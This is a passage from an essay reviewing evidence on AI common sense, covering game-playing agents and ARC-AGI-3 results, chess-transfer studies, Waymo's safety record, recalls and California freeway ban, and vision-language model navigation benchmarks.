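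Moufarek and Bolton say the direction has changed since AlphaGo because the real world "doesn't come with scores and rule books". SIMA agents therefore follow instructions instead of maximising a score.

Luo and colleagues describe a controlled study by Zhang and colleagues, who trained agents with 120 combinations of model size, amount of data and variety of game worlds. Early in training, the agents learned to handle the interface, which helped them in many different worlds. Later they learned about particular worlds, which helped only in those worlds or similar ones. So the most portable skill was using the controls, such as turning the camera with a mouse, which is useful but much less than common sense.

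Two smaller results in the survey support a mixed verdict on whether skill at games carries over. Yi and colleagues trained a small model on two or three browser games and tested it on two others, Doodle Jump and GeoDash. It completed the first task in 26 of 30 runs in one game and 24 of 30 in the other, compared with at most 19 and 12 for other methods. No method finished a longer task in the time allowed. The model got further on it than the others in Doodle Jump (39.4% of the way, against 24.3%), but not in GeoDash (58.0% against 59.6%). Jiang and colleagues had AI agents build 568 practice environments out of web games. Training a model on play in those environments raised its progress on a separate set of games from 30.0% to 53.1%.

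### Can AI learn a game it has never seen?

Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University who has long studied games, thinks such progress falls far short. In a 2026 paper, he and his colleagues argued that AI still can't learn a new game the way any keen player can. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes their claim that when a language model faces a game it hasn't seen before, "the result is almost certain failure".

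NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* describes a different weakness in each main approach to game-playing AI. Programs that learn by trial and error become so specialised that moving objects or changing colours on the screen can ruin their play. Search needs a fast, accurate simulator, which most modern games don't provide. Language models have learned mostly from text, and when they do well at a famous game, they often rely on software that people wrote for that game.

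The paper also compares learning speed. One trial-and-error program may need four million keyboard actions, about 37 hours of play, to finish a game, while people usually work out new mechanics in less than 10 hours. The program is an older kind of agent, so the comparison is weak evidence about language models. Togelius had more direct evidence from *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which tests language models on simple arcade games. He said of their performance, "They absolutely suck," in NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*

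Togelius and colleagues propose that a proper test would require an AI system to learn any of the top 100 games on Steam or Apple's App Store in the time a person would need. In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on a small scale. They made simplified versions of 100 popular games and compared seven models with 106 people, each of whom had two minutes per game. Although the software paused the game every second to give the models time to respond, the best model averaged only 8.5% of the median human score, and on 30 to 40% of the games the models made almost no progress. The models did worst in games that required memory, planning or working out how the game behaved.

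Those models date from 2025, and the picture has since changed quickly. The clearest record comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. A player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured squares and has a few possible actions. Nobody explains the rules, the controls or the goal. The score depends on completing levels and on using no more actions than people need when they first play. These are the results on games that the foundation keeps private:

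| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup that keeps earlier reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best at launch | 0.51% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The March and July figures come from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues), the September figures from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize), and the December figures from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). ARC Prize also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

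The gap between the last two columns has caused an argument. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other setup also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the score to the harness, meaning the software around the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) treats the same kind of setting as ordinary memory.

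OpenAI has the stronger argument about transfer. Togelius objected to software built for one particular game, but a setting that lets a model remember its own reasoning contains no information about any game. People also remember why they made their last move. Even the standard score rose from under 1% to 81.2% in nine months.

### How a model works out an unknown game

Skoutnev, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Twin*, show in detail how a language model can do this. Their system has the model write a small program that imitates the game, then plan inside that program. It works as follows:

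1. The program starts by predicting that no action changes anything.
2. The model makes a move in the real game. In one game, clicking on a tile changes its colour, so the prediction is wrong.
3. The model rewrites the program until it reproduces every move made so far. Until then, the system blocks any further moves.
4. The model guesses what a win might look like, for example a state in which some colour has disappeared, and searches for the shortest route there.
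5. It follows the route one move at a time and stops if the game departs from the prediction. If it arrives and the level doesn't end, it discards that guess and tries another.

Zeng and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games by itself. With Twin, it scored 93.3% and completed 179 of 183 levels. The rules were easier to work out than the goal, because the model could test its understanding of the rules with every move but could confirm the goal only by finishing a level. Even so, its first guess at the goal was right on 156 of the 179 levels it completed.

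AlphaZero's designers supplied its simulator, but in Twin the model writes its own after a few dozen moves. MuZero also learned its own model of the game, but from millions of positions. Twin is the most direct challenge to premise 4 in the games literature, because according to that premise, the abilities that closed domains do not supply include general competence at learning rules.

Although the games in ARC-AGI-3 are unfamiliar to the model, they are still closed domains. Their rules are fixed, nothing changes while the model thinks, and the same action in the same state has the same result. Twin depends on these properties. No program could predict every pixel of a street camera's next image, so a car that followed step 3 would never start driving. It would need a model that tolerates small errors but can identify the ones that matter.

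Performance also depends on whether a game waits for the player. Luo and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol on four sets of games, and it averaged 52.1 when the games paused for it and 17.6 when they kept running. A much smaller model, trained to play quickly, dropped only from 33.9 to 29.5. In another test, GPT-6.1 Sol took about 19 seconds per response, which is far too long for driving in traffic.

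One way to avoid the delay is to do the thinking beforehand. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Compiled Agency*, gave coding agents a description of a game, an interface to it and an empty file. The agents experimented with the game and wrote programs that play it without calling a language model. In the strategy game StarCraft II, their programs beat every built-in opponent that doesn't cheat, and the newest ones also beat the strongest opponent that does. Each program plays only one game, as Deep Blue did, but the agent that wrote it can write another program for a different game.

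Long games expose a different weakness, too little exploration. In *GameRecreationBench* (2026), agents play a game and then build a copy of it. The leading agents understood what they found, rebuilding about 90% of the gameplay they reached, but they reached at most a quarter of the gameplay available. Four agents based on Gemini 4 Argon did finish Minecraft's main quest, in about 27 hours, but they gave commands through a software library and did not have to read the screen or use a mouse.

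By September, therefore, Togelius and colleagues were wrong that failure was nearly certain, at least for turn-based puzzle games. Nobody has shown an AI system that can pass their harder test, which is to learn any of the 100 most popular games as fast as a person does, playing from the screen at normal speed.

### What chess does for people

In premise 4, the narrowness of chess programs is evidence that they lack something people have. The strength of that evidence depends partly on how much chess helps people with other tasks.

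In *Do the benefits of chess instruction transfer to academic and cognitive skills?* (2016), Sala and Gobet pooled 24 studies of schoolchildren. Those who had chess lessons scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on later tests, a modest but useful difference. However, hardly any of the studies gave the comparison group another new activity, so the comparison can't separate the effect of chess from any effect of a novel lesson or an enthusiastic visiting teacher. In *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017), Sala and Gobet found that the benefit shrinks towards zero as the controls improve.

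*Chess in Schools* (Jerrim, Macmillan and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial of about 4,000 children in 100 primary schools in England. Half the schools, chosen at random, received about 30 hours of chess lessons during the school day. A year after the lessons ended, the chess pupils were no better at mathematics than the others.

An older experiment, reported in *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973), suggests why. Players saw a position for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it. A master remembered far more pieces than a beginner when the position came from a real game, but most of the advantage disappeared when the pieces were placed at random. Masters had learned thousands of patterns that occur in chess rather than acquiring a better general memory, and knowing those patterns doesn't help with fractions.

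Skill at chess transfers weakly partly because of the nature of chess. A program that learns only chess has no obvious way to pick up common sense from it, and neither would a child who learned nothing else. The game programs are therefore poor evidence for a general bottleneck, because their narrowness could come from what they practised rather than from a limit on what such methods can learn.

People do differ from the programs in how much they bring to chess from elsewhere, even if little of what they learn from the game transfers to other tasks. A child learns the rules in an afternoon by using language, eyesight and earlier experience of taking turns and winning.

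### Is skill the right thing to measure?

Researchers have drawn two different lessons from these results. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, gave one in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, general methods of search and learning with more computing power eventually beat methods that built in human knowledge. If he is right, the way to get AI to navigate streets is to find a form of practice that scales, as the self-play driving work does.

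In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, argued that skill at a task does not measure intelligence, because a developer can reach any level of skill by giving a system unlimited practice or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it had. A person who played ten games of chess a day for 40 years would play 146,000 games. AlphaZero played about 300 times as many in training. On Chollet's view, its victory is evidence about chess and the price of computing, but hardly any evidence about intelligence.

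The same reasoning explains why ARC-AGI-3 has private games. One of its makers told Push to Talk, in *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, that AI companies could simply train on these games if they leaked. *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (2024) goes further and proposes games whose rules change during play, with no warning, earlier data or simulator.

One reply to Chollet is that his definition of intelligence doesn't describe what most people want from a machine. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and doesn't count how much practice that ability took. A passenger doesn't care whether a taxi's program drove a thousand kilometres or a billion in training. A company also pays for the practice only once and can then copy the program to every car, whereas each human driver has to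 learn separately.

The ARC-AGI-3 results support a second reply. Astra was trained on an enormous amount of text and other data, so in Chollet's terms its developers bought a great deal of skill. But that skill included the ability to learn unfamiliar games in fewer actions than most people need. If enough varied practice produces an efficient learner, buying skill is less distinct from having intelligence than the argument about AlphaZero suggests. Astra's prior training can still count against it under Chollet's definition. The test also measured only actions, so it didn't account for the almost $19,000 cost of the run that scored 99.9%.

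Practice can substitute for quick learning only where somebody can arrange it in advance. A simulator can replay a busy junction a million times, but it can't provide practice for an event nobody thought to include. A driver who meets such an event gets one attempt, in moving traffic, so it matters how much the driver can work out from very little experience.

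## What does the record of driverless cars show?

Premise 3 is that machines still perform much worse than people in unfamiliar, changing places. Driverless taxis are the largest test of this premise. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, gives more than half a million rides a week with nobody in the driver's seat (Sataua 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). That is enough driving to compare the cars with human drivers on similar streets, a comparison nobody can yet make for robots in kitchens.

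### From desert races to taxis

DARPA, the research agency of the US military, started the modern effort with three races. In 2004 it offered a million dollars for a vehicle that could drive itself about 140 miles across the Mojave Desert. No vehicle finished, and the one that got farthest, from Carnegie Mellon University, got stuck after about seven miles. The next year five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford University's entry won in just under seven hours. The 2007 race took place in a mock town on a former air base, where the vehicles had to obey traffic law among other moving cars. Six vehicles finished, but the course had no pedestrians or traffic lights, and DARPA gave the teams a description of the road network beforehand.

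Google hired several of the leading engineers from these races and in 2009 started the project that became Waymo. The forecasts that followed were too optimistic. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Ford announced in 2016 that it would have taxis without steering wheels on the road in 2021, and Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis the following year. Waymo opened a driverless service to the general public in October 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area. Machines had improved very quickly in the races, but the races left out most of the surprises of ordinary driving.

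Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was the first company to run a regular driverless service in the centre of a major American city, according to Brooks's *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026). In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually sensible after a collision, but the software had lost track of the woman underneath. Brooks adds that Cruise was not entirely open about what had happened. The company lost its driverless permits in California, and General Motors closed it in December 2024. According to a paper from the California State Assembly, 36 companies have permits to test cars with a safety driver, down from a peak of 58.

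### How a Waymo drives

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that the company's cars carry three kinds of sensor because each misses something. Lidar measures the shape and distance of objects by timing reflected laser pulses. Cameras detect signs and the colour of traffic lights. Radar measures how fast things are moving, and it works in heavy rain, fog and dust, which can obscure a camera's view.

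The car also has a detailed map, so it doesn't have to build one as it drives. Waymo treats the map as one more input, since a street can change overnight. The map already shows the permanent features, so the onboard computer can use its processing power for whatever is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign.

The system then predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path. A small change in the prediction can reverse the car's decision. Suppose a van has stopped in the car's lane and a cyclist is coming up behind on the left. The car should wait if the cyclist is about to pass, but if the cyclist is slowing down to let the car out, waiting holds everyone up.

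Early driverless cars used a separate program for each job, such as finding pedestrians, tracking cars or noticing that a light had changed. Waymo found these programs impossible to maintain at scale and replaced them with a few large models trained on a lot of data. This somewhat supports premise 1, which requires the abilities to work together. It also suggests that adding a program for each new difficulty, as an engineer might for a robot that can't recognise doors, eventually stops working.

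Waymo uses a separate validation layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, and can block it. The company did not go as far as using a single network that turns camera images directly into steering, because engineers would struggle to find out why such a network had made a mistake. The validation layer is also partly learned, so it doesn't consist only of rules that somebody has verified.

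Much of the practice takes place in simulation. Replaying a recording has limited use because the recorded traffic won't react if the car brakes or swerves. Waymo therefore uses simulations in which the other vehicles respond. These also allow trial-and-error training, as in the self-play experiments. Another AI system, the Critic, reviews both real and simulated driving for anything unsafe, illegal or uncomfortable, and leaves the most complex cases to engineers. The Critic can only help with mistakes it detects, and the same company built both it and the driver.

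### The people who help

When a driverless car cannot determine what to do, it can request remote assistance. As Brooks describes it, a person looks at images from the car's cameras and tells it how to behave, but the car still does the driving.

California publishes figures on how often this happens. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars in the state made 161,824 stops in which the remote team helped, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. That is about 1,760 a day, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles. The team helped just as often per mile as in the previous quarter, even though collisions, counting any contact however minor, fell from 291 to 201 while the cars drove 18% further. Two quarters is a short time, though, and the count doesn't show how many of the cars would have managed without help.

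Waymo also uses an app to pay gig workers around $20 for small jobs, such as closing a door that a passenger has left open. Tow-truck drivers use the same app to find stranded cars. Brooks treats all of this as human labour that the public doesn't see, and points out that "self-driving" originally meant a car with no driver, either on board or remote. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua, "It is not autonomous driving," and called it "highly automated" with many people behind the scenes.

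Of these kinds of help, only help with decisions bears on premise 3 and the question of general intelligence. A car may need someone to close its door simply because it has no arm. But if it needs a person to tell it whether it may cross a junction, it lacks either the judgement or the confidence to decide.

### The safety figures

In September 2026 Waymo published a comparison of its driverless cars with human drivers, covering 271 million driverless miles up to the end of June. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* reports that the cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured someone than human drivers would have had (841 fewer), and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or worse.

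If 841 fewer injury crashes is an 82% reduction from the number expected of human drivers, the expected number is 841/0.82 ≈ 1,026. Waymo's cars were therefore in about 1,026 − 841 = 185 injury crashes, whoever was at fault. That is 0.68 per million miles, compared with 3.8 for human drivers. Because Waymo rounded the percentage, the actual count could be anywhere from about 178 to 191.

The 185 crashes are fairly easy to count, because companies must report even minor ones. The 1,026 is an estimate, and most of the possible errors are in that figure. Turnbull (2026), in *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta*, reports that Waymo's researchers took police reports from Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, then narrowed them to similar types of vehicle, similar roads and the areas where Waymo operates. Without those filters, the comparison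 would be between city taxis and lorries on country roads.

Police reports miss many crashes by human drivers, including an estimated 32% of those that injure someone. If the 1,026 includes only reported crashes, the true human figure would be 1,026/0.68 ≈ 1,509, and Waymo's reduction would be 88%. If the researchers already corrected for this, 82% is the right figure, and Carscoops is wrong to increase it further.

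The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, published its own study in July 2026. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the study used federal crash data and left out the minor bumps that companies must report but drivers often don't. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, and human drivers had 4.06.

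| | Waymo's comparison | Insurance institute's study |
|---|---|---|
| Driving covered | 271 million miles, September 2020 to June 2026 | About 50 million miles, 2021 to 2024 |
| Crashes counted | Those that injured someone | Those serious enough for a police report |
| Expected from human drivers | About 1,026 | About 203 |
| Waymo's crashes | About 185 | About 64 |
| Difference | 82% fewer | 68% fewer |

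The two percentages don't conflict, because they cover different crashes and different years. The independent study gives more reason to trust the cars' safety record. It found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers also ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often, so the cars can't be avoiding crashes by braking so abruptly that the vehicles behind hit them.

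Two results look worse for Waymo. A larger share of its crashes than of human drivers' crashes happened in the dark, even though lidar and radar don't need daylight. But Waymo had far fewer crashes in total, so its crash rate in the dark could still be lower, and taxis may do more of their driving at night. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was slightly higher than the human one. The company was still testing there and had driven little, so the difference could be chance, or performance may drop in a new city.

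Both studies compare the cars with average drivers, including drunk, tired and distracted ones, and neither shows how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive person. This comparison is right for deciding whether robotaxis make roads safer, but it is less suitable for testing premise 3. A drunk driver still has general intelligence in the relevant sense, and a computer could beat the average driver largely by never getting distracted.

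Deaths are too rare to compare yet. At the national rate of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human driving over the same distance would have led to only about three. Reimer also told Sataua that Waymo's software keeps changing, so a six-year total partly reflects software the company no longer uses. And since the human benchmark is for ordinary streets, the comparison doesn't show how safe Waymo is on freeways, where it began carrying passengers in California only in November 2025.

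### The power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut spread across San Francisco and the traffic lights went dark. Drivers there must treat a dark signal like a stop sign, and Waymo had programmed its cars to do so. According to the company, which Brooks quotes, the cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests came in at once that the responses were delayed, and stationary Waymos blocked junctions across the city until the company suspended its service.

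A made-up example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose ten people each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 20 a minute, easily enough for the usual 15. If the power cut raises requests to 25 a minute, the queue grows by five a minute, and after an hour 300 cars are waiting. The next car to send a request will wait 15 minutes, probably stopped in the middle of a junction.

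Waymo said it had introduced the confirmations out of caution when its fleet was small. It would now give the cars information about power cuts so that they could act "more decisively". Brooks considered the confirmations a debugging feature that the company should have stopped needing before it put so many cars on the road. Both explanations describe an ordinary engineering mistake, and the 7,000 signals are evidence that the cars could mostly cope without help. But the plan for unusual situations was to ask a human, and it failed when one affected every car at once. Brooks asks what will happen in an earthquake, when the phone network may also be down.

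### Buses, floods and roadworks

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing. In autumn 2025 Waymo's cars stopped, but some drove on while the lights were still flashing. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. The software had long included a rule to avoid holding up buses. In August, engineers changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus, and it would then drive on to get out of the way.

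Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, and the company had updated every car by 17 November. Nobody was hurt. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the violations it knew of had happened after the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

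In April 2026 an empty Waymo made a different kind of mistake on a flooded road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove in. The sensors had worked, but the car responded wrongly to what they detected. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that, as a temporary remedy, Waymo kept its cars away from places and weather where faster roads were likely to flood.

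Roadworks on freeways have caused the most trouble. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases from the spring. In Phoenix, six Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs, five of them on the same day. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where people were working. Waymo said the software might have failed to recognise the construction zone or given more weight to avoiding another hazard. The company stopped freeway driving, updated the software to recognise roadworks better and slow down when in doubt, and arranged for more remote assistance. It began returning to freeways on 25 June and resumed carrying passengers on them in late July.

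*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports another eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. On 5 November, three Waymos entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it.

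On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars, changed Waymo's permit to bar it from every freeway in the state. The department called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" because Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered zones where workers and equipment were present (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). It reached this view despite the corrections Waymo had already made (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). The ban has no end date, and before it can be lifted, Waymo has to show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to roadworks, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

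Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident had caused no collisions or injuries. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the company also described the incidents as "largely isolated", which is hard to reconcile with eleven in six weeks. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, but kept testing there with specialists behind the wheel.

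On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, which Rivers says appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. The first recall concerned closed freeway lanes and had no permanent remedy yet. The second concerned police officers directing traffic by hand, and Waymo had already updated the software for it on 6 November. In the collision that led to the second recall, a Waymo had followed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked the officer from view. This is a simple example of partial observability. A person told to wait keeps waiting when a van passes in front of the officer, because the instruction still holds.

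### Missing common sense, or a long tail?

One interpretation of these failures is that the cars lack common sense and people supply it. Brooks comes closest to this view, since he emphasizes the hidden help that people give the cars. He expects that whether the business ever makes money depends on how often people have to intervene.

The other reading is that engineers are working through a long tail of events, many kinds that are each rare but together common enough to matter. If there were 10,000 kinds of odd event and each happened once in 100 million miles, a fleet would meet one of them every 10,000 miles. Engineers would have to deal with a great many kinds before the cars became noticeably more reliable, but they wouldn't need a new idea about intelligence.

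The long-tail reading explains the crash figures much better. If driving on city streets required the whole cluster of human abilities, machines without it should not have so few crashes over 271 million miles, even with remote help every 200 miles. Remote helpers can't account for the low number of crashes, because a collision usually develops in a second or two, too fast for them to look at the pictures and reply. The fall in California's collision rate also fits the long-tail reading, as does the school-bus fault, which came from a particular software change, according to the filing.

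The common-sense reading better explains the mistakes that came back. Roadworks are common, and any engineer would expect a car to meet them. Waymo knew about the problem in April, changed the software in June and had the same kind of incident in October. A driver who understands what cones are for doesn't need to have seen every arrangement of them, even though the tail may consist of unusual versions of ordinary things, such as cones with wide gaps between them. KataGo's trouble with rings of stones similarly came back after retraining. The flooded road also fits this reading, since the car had detected the water and still drove in.

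Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks in the headlines. There are no published figures for how many closed lanes the cars handled correctly, so nobody can work out a failure rate, and human drivers also stray into roadworks and pass school buses. The incidents also come in clusters because every car runs much the same software. Seven cars can easily make the same mistake at the same roadworks on the same day, which would be unlikely with seven human drivers. Eleven incidents may therefore reflect only a handful of separate faults.

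The long-tail reading also has a weakness, because Waymo has dealt with part of the tail by avoiding it. Its immediate response to floods was to stay away from them, and when freeway lanes were closed, it stopped using the freeways. That is responsible, and sensible people also avoid driving in storms. But Waymo's good crash figures come from places and conditions it chose, on streets it had mapped in advance, so they show how well its cars drive in a changing place more than in an unfamiliar one.

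Premise 3 is therefore false for avoiding crashes on mapped city streets, where Waymo's cars do better than the average driver. It still looks true for working out what to do when a police officer, a flood or a row of cones overrides the usual rules. Evidence for the long-tail reading would include a steady fall in requests for help as the fleet enters new cities, or a lasting fix for the cars' problems with roadworks.

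For scenes such as an officer directing traffic after a collision, Waymo has turned to vision-language models, which learn from both images and text and can reason about what a gesture means in context. This complicates the argument further, because if these models solve the remaining cases, then driving does require something like common sense and AI is capable of it.

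## How well do today's general-purpose models find their way in unfamiliar places?

Researchers can test vision-language models more directly in buildings than on roads. They give a model the view from a robot's camera and a destination in a building, and let it choose every move. Most of these tests use simulated copies of real homes and offices. A person can attempt the same task with the same pictures, so researchers can test premise 3 by comparing human and model scores.

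### How researchers score navigation

Three navigation tasks are standard. In a point-goal task, the agent must reach a spot at a given distance and direction, such as 8 metres ahead and 3 to the left. In an object-goal task, it must find something, such as a sink, without knowing which room to look in. In vision-and-language navigation, it follows a written route, for example out of a bedroom, down the hallway and into the third room on the left.

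The success rate is the share of runs in which the agent stops close enough to the goal. An agent that walks past the goal without stopping fails. A second measure, success weighted by path length (SPL), also penalises detours. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Isolation*, define it as

SPL = (1/N) × Σ Sᵢ × ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ).

N is the number of runs. Sᵢ is 1 if run i succeeded and 0 if it failed, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest path to the goal, and pᵢ is the length of the path the agent took.

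Suppose an agent makes four runs, each with a shortest path of 10 metres. It walks 10 metres in the first run, 20 in the second and 40 in the third, and reaches the goal each time. In the fourth it walks 12 metres and stops in the wrong room. The runs score 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. The success rate is 75%, but the SPL is 1.75/4, or about 44%.

SPL is bound to be low when the agent has to search, because it compares the agent's path with the shortest one it could take if it already knew where the object was. In *OpenFrontier*, Padilla-Cerdio, Sun and colleagues (2026) report a success rate of 77.3% and an SPL of 35.6% for finding objects in one set of scanned homes. Their system marks each opening onto unseen space in the camera image and asks a vision-language model how likely that opening is to lead to the goal. In one bedroom, with a living room as the goal, the model gave a probability of 0.8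 to a clear doorway, 0.15 to a corner behind an armchair and 0.05 to a gap beside the bed. The system multiplies this probability by the estimated amount of unseen space behind the opening and divides by the distance. If the doorway were 4 metres away and the corner 1 metre, with equal space behind them, the doorway would still score higher, by 0.20 to 0.15. Stein's group had to train a model to make such predictions about buildings, but a general-purpose model can already make them.

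By 2020, reinforcement learning had nearly solved point-goal tasks in simulation. The blind agents that Wijmans and colleagues studied did this kind of task. But the simulators made it easier than it is for a real robot by giving the agent exact measurements of how far it had moved and, in some cases, letting it slide along a wall after bumping into it. Agents that relied on this help did much worse on real robots, whose position estimates drift and which stop when they hit a wall.

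### A camera and four moves

*Embodied Agents Take Control* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen general-purpose models on navigation without training them for it. A model could either take one picture with a forward-facing camera or send a short series of moves (forward, left, right and stop). For some tasks it could also tilt the camera. It had no map or distance sensor, and it received no report of its position or of collisions. Each model made 100 runs on each of six established tests, and one person per test made the same runs through the same interface.

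| Test | Task | Best general-purpose model | Human tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2R-CE | Follow a written route | 83% (Claude Fable 5.1) | 94% |
| RxR-CE | Follow a written route | 89% (GPT-6 Astra) | 83% |
| HM3D, version 1 | Find an object | 81% (GPT-6 Astra) | 85% |
| HM3D, version 2 | Find an object | 91% (GPT-6 Astra) | 89% |
| MP3D | Find an object | 69% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 71% |
| HM-EQA | Explore and answer a question | 81% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 87% |

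The table somewhat favors the models because it compares the best of fourteen with a single person, but the remaining gap on these tests is still small. Zhou and colleagues also compared the models with programs that companies had trained specifically to navigate. The best published score for such a program on R2R-CE is 77.4%, achieved by Robostral Navigate, which learned from a very large number of simulated routes. That score covers the full test rather than a sample of 100 runs, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that general-purpose models now rival specialized ones at following routes.

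The comparison is weaker for finding objects, because the researchers relaxed the scoring. They accepted a stop within 1 metre of an approved viewing spot, instead of the original 0.1 metres. This raised the human tester's score on the first HM3D test from 43% to 85%. The relaxed rule is more sensible, since a person should be able to find a television in a house, and a test that says otherwise is probably flawed. But it makes older published scores a poor basis for comparison. The researchers also couldn't rule out that the companies had trained their models on these tests, in which case the buildings were more familiar to the models than they seem.

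Navigation aids helped a weak model much more than a strong one. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, completed only 5% of the R2R-CE routes by itself, but 43% when a separate program suggested places to walk to and the model only had to pick one. Opus 5.5 gained almost nothing from choosing among suggestions this way. Its success rate fell from 82% to 65% and 69% when the researchers put it inside two older navigation systems, which fix the order in which the model looks, plans and moves. It did best, at 88%, when it could use the suggestions and a map built by SLAM but was free to ignore them.

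### Thirty-one errands for a robot dog

Zhou and colleagues then had an older model, Claude Fable 5, control a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot about the size of a dog. They gave the model 31 errands in a laboratory and an office, with the same camera view and moves.

| Kind of errand | Trials | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Go to something nearby | 5 | 4, and 1 partial |
| Choose a destination by checking a condition | 4 | 4 |
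| Pick out the right object among several | 3 | 2 |
| Go somewhere and report what is there | 4 | 4 |
| Deliver something to a person | 1 | 1 |
| Complete a route in several stages | 6 | 3 |
| Count things | 2 | 0 |
| Go through a doorway | 6 | 3; the camera failed in 1 |

The researchers invented the errands to probe particular abilities, so the total of 21 successes is little guide to how often the robot would succeed in ordinary use. The pattern is more informative, and the robot did well when everything it needed was in front of it. When told to go to a purple mouse pad if 1 + 1 is 3 and to some yellow tape otherwise, it went to the tape. It recognised itself as a robot dog in the reflection of a glass door. In the delivery, where it only had to pretend to carry a remote control, it picked out the right person by their white shoes.

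Doorways caused trouble because the robot's camera is at the front and most of its body is behind the camera. Two trials had the same starting point and the same instruction to go out and turn left. In one, the robot drove all the way through before turning. In the other, it turned as soon as the camera was clear, and its rear caught on the edge of the wall. In a different doorway, the model worked out that the robot's unseen rear was stuck and freed it with small turns. So the model could reason about the robot's body, but it didn't do so reliably.

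Another failure came from the interface. The robot had to leave a room, reach a lift and then turn right towards a fire hydrant. The model commanded a turn of about 90°, but the robot turned only about 11° and the software reported the full turn. The model then sent the robot in the wrong direction. A better model might have detected the error from the next picture, but a sensor that reported the actual turn would be a simpler fix.

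The remaining failures mostly involved keeping track of things over time. On one errand, the robot was supposed to turn right after passing two pillars, but it turned after the third. The model could count objects in a single picture, but it lost count as the robot passed the pillars. On another errand, the robot had to turn around and return to a robot arm, but it stopped at a cart holding a monitor and reported that it had found the arm.

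### Why other tests give much lower scores

Sun and colleagues built a test that combines tasks researchers usually run separately. Under a single instruction, a robot might have to find an object, follow a walking person and then return to the start, without crowding anyone on the way. The simulator also models weight and friction, so a robot can get stuck or fall over.

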